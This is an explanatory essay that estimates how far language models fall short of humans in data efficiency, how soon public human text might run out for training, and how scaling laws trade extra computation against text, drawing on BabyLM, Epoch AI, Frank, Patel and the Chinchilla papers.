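# What human-level data efficiency in AI would imply for data limits and forecasts

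## What data efficiency means and how far AI is from the human level

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are very data-efficient. After hearing and reading something like 100 million words, a twelve-year-old speaks fluently and can learn a new board game from a spoken explanation. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, which would take a person thousands of lifetimes of non-stop reading.

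People learn from less data than current AI models do, though nobody fully understands how. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia AI, concludes from this that some learning algorithm, training objective or network design, or a mix of them, must make it possible to learn more from each example. He also worries that developers are running out of new data to train on. If AI could learn from as little data as people do, that shortage might matter less. A system might also learn a job from the modest experience that one workplace provides, and forecasts that assume AI will keep needing as much data as it does today would need redoing. How much of this follows depends on the size of the gap between AI and people, and reasonable ways of measuring it give results that differ by a factor of several thousand.

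### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words tend to be a single token, while rarer ones break into several (*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, 2025). A model's vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a nominal rate of about 1.3 tokens per English word, so a hundred million words is about 130 million tokens. The difference hardly matters for comparisons this rough.

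A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The largest models have trillions of them. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model's average error at this is its loss, so a lower loss is better. It is calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text.

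Loss falls with more data along a fairly predictable curve. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses the standard form:

L = E + B / D^β

Here D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that no learner could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. B and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. When β is about 0.3, near the published fits for language models, halving the removable part of the loss takes about ten times as much data. A more data-efficient learner reaches the same loss L with less data.

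*Reading Without a Reader* follows a small open model, Pythia-160m, through training on about 300 billion tokens. Its uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 63,000 equally likely options to choosing among about 50. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, its accuracy rose from chance to 74%. That is a mediocre score after training on more than two thousand times as many words as a child gets by age thirteen.

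Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses, roughly six per parameter per token. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss. Developers have mostly tried to save compute and rarely data, so a training set's token count reflects how much text was worth using and is only weak evidence of the least text that would have sufficed for the same model.

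Data efficiency also differs from compute efficiency. A learner can go over the same text repeatedly (each full pass is an epoch), which uses more compute but no more data. The BabyLM Challenge, a recurring competition to train language models on no more language than a child gets, allows this. Its organisers generally did not count repeated passes over a text as more text (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). So an AI could match a child's data efficiency and still cost more to train than today's models.

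### From scratch, one more skill, on the spot

People use "data efficiency" for at least three amounts of data, and an AI can be far behind on one and close on another.

The word counts concern training from scratch: everything a learner takes in between knowing nothing and being competent.

An already trained system also needs data to learn each new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks the contrast with humans is starkest here. By his account, each skill that a leading AI company wants in its models takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and scoring guides, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. The model then practises each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel's evidence is loose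 (job advertisements, and the revenue of the firms that sell such data), and he doesn't count the examples needed per skill. But those firms earn billions of dollars a year, and their customers probably wouldn't pay that much if a handful of examples were enough.

Finally, in-context learning is learning within a single task from material in the model's input, with its parameters unchanged. Current models do this well. Given the manual for unfamiliar software, a good model will often use the software correctly after one reading. But Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, observed that this ability seems to appear only at very large scales of training data, and that models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent autocompletion at best. What the model learns is also lost when the material leaves the input, unless something writes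 it into the parameters.

Language models can be more data-efficient than people at rote memory. They sometimes memorise a passage after a handful of exposures, far fewer than a person needs, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025).

### Counting the words

The usual estimate of how many words a person hears while growing up is BabyLM's 100 million. Warstadt and colleagues started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That comes to 24 to 84 million over twelve years, which they rounded up. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

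Both are midpoints of a wide range. Frank put the lower bound for a 20-year-old at 30 million words, for someone who grew up around little talk and never read much. His upper bound, for a keen reader, was 400 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for the average college-aged person. In *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016), Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues calculated that a 20-year-old who got all language from conversation would have met 234 million words, and one who watched the BBC's main channel constantly would have met 545 million. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 2.1 billion, a useful ceiling because nobody reads that much.

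AI training sets have grown quickly. Frank puts the training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 500 billion tokens. More recent open models have used far more: Llama 3.1 used about 15 trillion, Qwen 3 about 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout about 40 trillion (some of them encoding images). The companies with the strongest closed models mostly keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates them at somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions.

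Dividing one set of numbers by the other, at 1.3 tokens to the word, gives the following ratios.

| Human learner | Words | GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) | A 40-trillion-token model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 20, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 13,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Age 12, BabyLM convention | 100 million | 3,800 times | 310,000 times |
| Adult, 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 1,900 times | 150,000 times |
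| Age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 960 times | 77,000 times |
| Age 20, non-stop reading from birth | 2.1 billion | 180 times | 15,000 times |

This explains why published estimates of the gap disagree. The report on the first BabyLM round estimated that models used roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) put the figure at roughly 100,000 to 1 million times.

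All these ratios compare how much data each learner consumed, not how much each would need to reach the same result. On some measures, a model can do well with as little data as a child gets. The winning entries in the first BabyLM round were trained on at most 100 million words, yet they outscored models trained on trillions on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding. If grammar were all that mattered, most of the gap would already be gone. On other measures, there is no human figure to compare with. People are poor at predicting the next word of arbitrary text because they know fewer facts and turns of phrase than a large model does, so no amount of reading would bring a person's loss down to a leading model's. Some of a model's training data also goes toward breadth that no person has. No 20-year-old knows pharmacology, maritime law and forty languages, so a fair comparison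 would count only the data relevant to what the person can do.

However, Frank expected much of the gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the evaluations that researchers give to language models despite having encountered far less language. That still seems right for general competence, though nobody has measured the gap under matched conditions.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

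Children learn from seeing, touching and moving as well as from hearing words. A toddler, for example, probably learns most of what "dog" means from encounters with dogs. If that experience counts as data, the comparison with AI changes a lot.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this argument with a calculation in 2024. He multiplied the two million fibres in the optic nerves by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. The total is more than fifty times the bytes in a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The rate per fibre looks too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, which is closer to 10 bits per fibre than 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the information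 from the first.

With those corrections, a child receives about 12 million bits of visual information a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million waking seconds before the age of twelve. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. The child therefore receives 15 times as much information as the corpus holds, which reverses the usual gap between humans and AI.

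Patel also counts the senses but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, at most a hundredth of what a leading model is trained on. The two estimates differ in how much of the eye's signal they count. Patel's range works out to between a few dozen and a couple of thousand tokens per waking second, whereas 12 million bits a second would be about 3 million tokens at the rate for text. The larger figure surely includes a great deal of repetition, since one moment's view of a kitchen is almost the same as the next, but nobody has a good way to say how much.

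People who lack a sense are evidence that the sheer quantity of sensory data doesn't explain human learning. Vision makes up nearly all of the sensory stream, measured in bits, yet people born blind and deafblind people are no less intelligent than anyone else, except on tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is still enough.

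This seems close to decisive against the bit count, but weaker against the idea that some contact with the world helps. Blind children still have touch, movement and other people, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that although they learn language largely without trouble, research links visual grounding to faster learning. Machines can use visual input too. Scientific American reported that Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera on one child's head, and that it learned to match some nouns to what they refer to. That is far short of learning a language, though 61 hours is only a very small fraction of a childhood.

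There is little evidence that children's advantage over language models comes from hearing better words in a better order. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found that speech to children was not uniquely valuable for training language models, and concluded that the advantage more likely lies in how children learn. BabyLM entrants who ordered their training text from easy to hard mostly gained little. However, these experiments can't reproduce conversation, in which a child can ask about something it didn't understand and get an answer.

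### Evolution and earlier learning

Another way to shrink the gap is to count evolution as pretraining for the brain. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers, so perhaps our ancestors' experience should count as part of the human training data. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with a brain whose structure helps them acquire that knowledge quickly.

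Patel objects that the human genome is too small to store a list of the brain's connection strengths. It has about 3 billion letters, of which 1 to 2 percent code for proteins. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, though at two bits a letter it is under one. A leading model takes up terabytes, and the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. The genome can hold something like the choices a developer makes before training starts, such as how to lay out the network, what to treat as success, and how fast to adjust. The connection strengths, which are the equivalent of a model's parameters, then have to be set within each lifetime.

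That rules out inherited parameters, but not a compact inheritance that makes learning fast. A few megabytes of well-chosen structure could save a learner an enormous number of examples. AI developers would like to have such a short recipe for learning from little data. The genome argument suggests that the recipe is short, but not how hard it would be to find, and evolution needed a very large number of lives to find it.

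Many of the most striking comparisons weaken once they include what a person learned earlier in life. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at 30 miles an hour is over 300 million hours, or about 17 million times as much. But the teenager has also spent some 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Including those hours reduces the ratio to about 3,600, in line with Patel's own figure of three to four orders of magnitude. At the same speed, Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles on public roads take only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are not the same as miles used in training, and a network small enough to run on a car's computer probably needs more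 data than a larger one.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much adults rely on what they already know. People finished a simple platform video game in under two minutes. When the researchers redrew it so that ladders, keys and enemies were unrecognizable, people took more than twenty minutes to finish the same game.

Frank's 2026 study suggests that the human advantage is more than a head start. He fitted a model of word learning to repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children who spoke English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as t^κ, where t is the child's age. If evidence for words accumulated at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by well over a thousand. Older children need far fewer exposures to learn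 a word than younger ones.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, an older and smaller type of language model, on 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. Their κ stayed near 1, which means that more text kept helping at the same proportional rate and the models did not get better at learning.

The result comes from parents' reports and the fit of a statistical model, not from experiments on the children. Some of the acceleration must be due to maturation, since memory and processing speed improve a lot over those years. The GPT-2 models were also far too small to show the in-context learning that large models acquire. Still, if Frank is right, the gap widens as the child learns, so no single multiplier describes it and a head start alone wouldn't explain it.

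### What depends on the size of the gap

The brain is also much bigger than any current model, if a synapse counts as a parameter, and scaling laws can help estimate how much of its advantage size could explain. Leaving that question open, a defensible range for the gap in data efficiency is from hundreds of times to a million times. Estimates near the bottom count sensory experience generously or use older models, while estimates near the top compare the largest training sets with a person who has heard little language. For current models and language alone, the most natural estimate is tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times.

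Some consequences hold anywhere in that range. Even a 300-fold gain in data efficiency would cut 40 trillion training tokens to about 130 billion, a small fraction of what developers already have, so a shortage of public text would no longer prevent them from building a model as able as today's.

Other implications depend heavily on the size of the gap. If it is a factor of a million, an AI with human efficiency would need only 40 million tokens, or about 300 books. A mid-sized company's files, or the literature of a minor scientific field, could then be enough to train a capable system from scratch. If the gap is a factor of 300, hardly any single organisation would have enough data. And if the lower figure is right because people learn much of what they know through their senses, the AI would still need a huge amount of data, but from video and touch instead of text.

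What a system could learn on the job depends much more on how much data it needs to learn one more skill than on any of these ratios. The evidence on this is the weakest of all, and comes mostly from job advertisements and driving hours. People also disagree about whether automation requires learning on the job.

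## Counts of human text and projections of when it runs out

Much of the worry about a shortage of text goes back to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper estimated how much public human-written text exists, projected how fast training sets would grow, and calculated when a single training run would use all of it. In the 2024 revision, the median year is 2028, which is close enough now to check the forecast against models trained since the revision.

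### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues combined three estimates to calculate how many tokens of web text search engines can reach. Google's index, which they used as a stand-in, holds around 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, based on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. A token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count.

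As a check, they also estimated the amount of text from the people who write it. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over all years. As expected, this total is well above the figure for the indexed web, because it includes closed platforms and private messages.

The raw count then needs a correction for quality, because a lot of web text doesn't improve a model. In 2023, for example, Marion and colleagues got their best results by keeping only a tenth of the web text they started with. From experiments like this, Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable after duplicates are removed.

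Correcting for repetition, by contrast, raises the estimate. Models keep learning from repeated text, though less on each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated that repetition makes a collection worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because the higher values would require far more passes than anyone makes in practice.

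Keeping 20 percent of the 510 trillion tokens for quality and multiplying by 4 for repetition yields about 400 trillion, the paper's figure. Epoch AI's summary gives the usually cited figure of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure includes repeats, and the amount of distinct text is roughly 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

Estimates of how much usable text exists depend on training methods as much as on the size of the web. Epoch's 2022 estimate put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and scientific papers do, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models tolerate repeated text, which raised it another two to five times. These findings pushed the projected date back from 2024 to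 2028, although the web was much the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes current training sets as close to that limit. This looks too low as a limit on usable text. One open collection of web text in almost 200 languages holds 30 trillion tokens after filtering and deduplication, and Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-generated data. But some of Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens may be repeats, and the lower figure may just reflect a stricter standard for quality.

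### The projected date

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. The largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on compute, because developers need more compute to train on larger datasets.

The compute-based projection relies on a standard recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter for compute-optimal training. At six operations per parameter per token, a budget of C operations calls for a training set of

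D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. A hundred times as much compute therefore calls for ten times as much text. With equal weight on the two projections, demand meets the stock in 2028 in the median case, at a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

The recipe minimises the cost of training a model but leaves out the cost of running it. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because each answer then costs less to produce. This is called overtraining, and it uses up text sooner. Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and brings the projected date forward to 2027. Raising it a hundredfold takes ten times as much text, and Epoch calculated that the stock would have run out in 2025. Epoch's simple model of revenues and costs suggested that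 overtraining by as much as a hundredfold could be profitable.

Developers overtrain small models the most. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly a hundredfold. NVIDIA trained the 30-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) on more than 20 trillion tokens, over 30 times the compute-optimal ratio. The largest models are still trained on more text than that, so overtraining small models doesn't bring forward the date when one training run uses the whole stock.

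### The forecast against the training sets of 2026

The earliest date in Epoch's interval has arrived, and no developer has disclosed a text training set anywhere near 300 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media to make Kimi K2.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* on 27 trillion. DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion, more than double the 14.8 trillion it used for V3, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). The largest clear figure from 2026 is for *LongCat-2.0*, which Meituan trained on 35 trillion or more.

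These counts aren't exactly comparable, since developers divide text into tokens differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), for instance, would be more than 15 trillion with other recent tokenizers, but a difference of a fifth doesn't matter much here.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave a much larger number. When it released its M3 model in June 2026, it announced that it could now scale its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens. The data mixes text with images and other media, and MiniMax didn't say how much of it is text or state outright that M3 was trained on that many tokens. If it were all text, it would match the bottom of Epoch's range for the stock of human text.

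Excluding MiniMax, growth has been slower than the forecast assumed. At 2.4 times a year, the 10 to 15 trillion tokens of 2024 would have grown to roughly 60 to 85 trillion in 2026, but the largest disclosed training sets have stayed at 35 to 40 trillion since Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout in 2025. The remaining text may be too low in quality to be worth training on, or developers may have found better uses for their compute. The companies with the strongest closed models may also have gone well beyond these figures without disclosing it.

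If growth resumes from 35 trillion tokens in mid-2026 and the largest training set doubles every year, it would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2029. With a stock of 100 trillion, the date would be around the end of 2027, and with 1,000 trillion it would be 2031. The original forecast therefore holds up reasonably well, with the central date about a year later than forecast. But if training sets have stopped growing, the method gives no date.

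Shortage also sets in gradually, because developers use the best text first and each further trillion tokens is probably worth less than the one before. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that limits on data quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing what developers gain from training on more text.

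Epoch has become less worried about the limit. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images were equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that these couldn't prevent a bottleneck. Two months after the revised forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that text and other media together would supply between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treated continued growth in data as feasible until 2030. The reasons it considered most credible for a slowdown included investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy, but not a shortage of data.

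Estimates of the amount of video data are uncertain because they depend on how much of a picture counts as information. Epoch counts one second of video as about 30 tokens, and one second of the signal from a person's eyes as about 3 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the supply of video at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion tokens, but adds that a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from video.

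### How long better data efficiency would postpone the limit

An AI that needed only 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a typical adult, would use less than a millionth of Epoch's 300 trillion. Even a thousand such systems, each trained for a different profession with no text in common, would use less than a thousandth.

If developers want a system with a fixed level of ability, such as an AI that can do an ordinary accountant's job, a gain of this size removes the limit for good. They then need less text than is available.

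Developers may instead want the lowest possible loss, in which case they'll eventually run out of text again. Each halving of the removable loss takes about ten times as much text, so going from 40 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would cut it by a little less than half. A thousandfold gain in data efficiency would allow three more halvings, and a millionfold gain would allow six.

How long that would take depends on how quickly demand for text grows. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the square-root rule implies that the text needed doubles every year, so a one-off G-fold gain in data efficiency postpones exhaustion by log₂ G years. The table also gives the delays at the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

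| One-off gain in data efficiency | Delay if text needs double yearly | Delay if they grow 2.4 times yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 300 times | 8.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 times | 17 years | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 16 years |

Estimates of the human advantage in data efficiency range from 300 times to a million times, a difference of only about twelve years with yearly doubling.

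These delays assume that developers use the whole gain to save text, which they probably wouldn't do. If models learned more from each token, the best use of a fixed compute budget would be a larger model trained on somewhat less text. Under the square-root rule, the amount of text would fall by a factor of √G instead of G, and the delays would be half as long, although the models would be much better by the time the text ran out.

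A millionfold gain in data efficiency would delay the shortage by only twenty years if compute quadrupled every year throughout, a trillionfold increase. Chips, electricity and money would almost certainly run out first, making the delay longer. Epoch estimates that the largest training run likely to be feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations. Compute-optimal training at that scale would require roughly 800 trillion tokens, so a threefold gain in data efficiency would make the existing stock sufficient if developers kept to the planned model size.

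Data efficiency may also keep improving. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because models use data better. Nobody knows how large that part is. If data efficiency alone doubled every year, it would cancel the growth in demand and the text would never run out.

Progress also wouldn't stop as soon as developers reached the limit, because they could train larger models on the same amount of text. Epoch expected this to be equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

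### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer can have plenty of text and still lack the data it needs. Forethought distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. More Wikipedia articles of the usual sort would add quantity. Step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would add quality, because they show a familiar skill at a higher standard. Data that adds coverage shows skills or knowledge missing from the training set. For instance, a training set might include finished financial spreadsheets but nothing that shows how an analyst builds one.

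Human-level data efficiency would mostly solve the problem of data quantity. Epoch's count of the stock of human text and the delays above both concern quantity.

Human-level data efficiency would also help with data quality. A developer that needed only 200 million tokens, about 1,500 books' worth, could choose the best 1,500 books for its purpose. The learner might not even need such careful selection, since people learn from ordinary, messy experience. But selecting from human text can't yield examples better than the best human work. Someone or something would have to produce those, which Forethought expects to be harder than collecting the work of existing experts, though not impossible.

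Data efficiency helps least with coverage. Suppose the web contains ten worked examples of some obscure repair. Today's models may need thousands, whereas a person could learn it from ten, so an AI with human efficiency could use much of the rare material that is already public. If there are no examples, efficiency doesn't help directly. The AI might work out the method from related knowledge, as a good mechanic would, but however efficient it is, it can't deduce an isolated fact that nobody has written down, such as which valve sticks on a particular factory's machine. A system trained on 200 million tokens would also have roughly one person's knowledge, and would need much more text to match the breadth of current models.

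Some of the missing information exists but is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed content platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, and the researchers doubted that developers could use much of this text. Training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, the text is probably low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it. Company records are usually more valuable per word but no easier to get. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

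Better data efficiency would reduce how many parties have to agree to the use of those records, though it wouldn't remove the need for permission. If one firm's files were enough to teach an AI the firm's work, the firm could have a system trained for its own use without pooling its data with competitors'. Forethought expects deals in which the resulting AI works only for the company that supplied the data. It concedes that employees may resist, and that companies may not trust the AI developer to keep the agreement.

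Gathering new data would become much easier too. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At the same speed, about two dozen people could write 200 million tokens in a year. Forethought imagines a thousand people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience per job. That would be ample for an AI that learned as people do. For a role that only one person holds, the AI would have to learn more slowly from that person, like an apprentice.

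No amount of text can supply knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, a system needs the result of a trial to find out whether a new drug works. Data efficiency could reduce the number of trials needed but not eliminate them.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Without human-level data efficiency, developers already stretch human text with synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. The potential volume is large, since OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

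When Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast, the evidence on synthetic data was mixed. A model's output contains too little of the rare material in human writing. A second model trained on that output loses more of it, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic, a failure called model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. But synthetic data was already working well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

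Synthetic data has since become a large part of ordinary training sets. In NVIDIA's English web dataset, Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. The share was larger for a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee. According to Arcee's *Trinity Large*, over 8 trillion of the model's 17 trillion training tokens, or nearly half, were generated by other models. The Decoder reported that most of these, about 6.5 trillion, were rewritten web text, and that the rest included around 1 trillion tokens of multilingual material and 0.8 trillion of code.

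Rewriting can also rescue text that developers would otherwise throw away. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rephrase web pages, rewarding it for quality and faithfulness to the original. If 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable as is, perfect recycling of the rest would multiply the supply of distinct text by 2.5 to 10. This is an upper bound, since rewriting can't add information to a page that has none. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead trains a generator to keep extracting useful new material from the same limited body of human writing.

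Rewritten text probably helps because current models learn inefficiently. They seem to need to see a fact in many wordings and contexts before they can use it well, and rewriting supplies the extra wordings. A person who has understood a page gains little from reading twenty paraphrases of it, so much of this synthetic text would lose its value if AI became as data-efficient as people. Rewriting text and improving data efficiency are both ways to cope with a shortage of text, but neither supplies facts that the original text lacked.

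Microsoft AI relied on human-generated data, which suggests that human text was still plentiful enough in 2026 for a company that could license some of it.

Reinforcement learning loosens the limit by letting a model learn from its own attempts. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This requires tasks and a way to score them more than it requires text. The model can also exceed its human examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Forethought judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

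This works best where answers are quick and easy to check. A test suite can check a program in seconds, but there is no quick way to check whether a legal strategy was wise or a research question was worth asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attempts to train separate models to judge such cases. Skills learned this way also seem to transfer only modestly to other tasks, so developers may have to build practice tasks for each kind of work they want done. Forethought suggests that automating AI research alone could require such tasks for most parts of the job, or recordings of researchers' screens as they work.

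## What scaling laws say about trading data for computation

A developer that is short of text can still buy more chips and train a larger model, which can reach the same loss on less text but uses more computation. The usual way to estimate this trade-off is a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. According to this formula, the first reductions in text take little extra computation, but further reductions soon reach a limit. Even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth as much text as an ordinary one, whereas people manage with thousands of times less.

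### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted one equation to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This adds a term for model size to the formula that Frank used. N is the number of parameters, D is still the number of tokens, and E is still the loss that no learner could remove. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and would remain even if the model trained forever on unlimited text. The third is the penalty for finite training, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to a limited sample of text and a limited number of training steps. Their models saw less than one full pass of the data, so the fit can't separate these two causes.

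The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms come to 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16.

These constants turned out to be wrong, although the form of the equation held up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published scatter plot by reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot. The published formula didn't fit them. One reason was that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors when it should have summed them. The same fault produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected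 formula is

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The corrected constants also agree with the original paper's two other methods, which put compute-optimal training at about 20 tokens per parameter. The old constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under different ways of counting parameters. But the individual constants are still uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) is about how different constants can fit the same runs about equally well.

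### How much text a larger model saves

Suppose a developer with a fixed compute budget makes its model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%. The parameter term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. At the compute-optimal split, neither this change nor its reverse lowers the loss, so the two effects must cancel:

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the total removable loss is (1 + β/α) times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by that factor without raising the loss. The smaller amount of text, D′, satisfies

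B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B / D^β

so the saving is

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving is about 8.5-fold with the original constants and about 7.1-fold with the corrected ones. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, refitted the formula on newer data and got quite different exponents, 0.283 for parameters and 0.435 for data, but these also give a saving of about 8.5-fold. Patel's claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that size alone saves only about tenfold rests on this calculation. A 300-fold saving would require both exponents to be around 0.12, well below those in any of these fits.

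The price of each further saving rises steeply. These are the costs of matching a compute-optimal model on less text, using the corrected constants:

| Text used | Size of the model | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One third | 6.2 times | 2.1 times |
| One fifth | 62 times | 12 times |
| One seventh | 240,000 times | 35,000 times |

Halving the text is a bargain. Beyond a fifth, the trade is hopeless.

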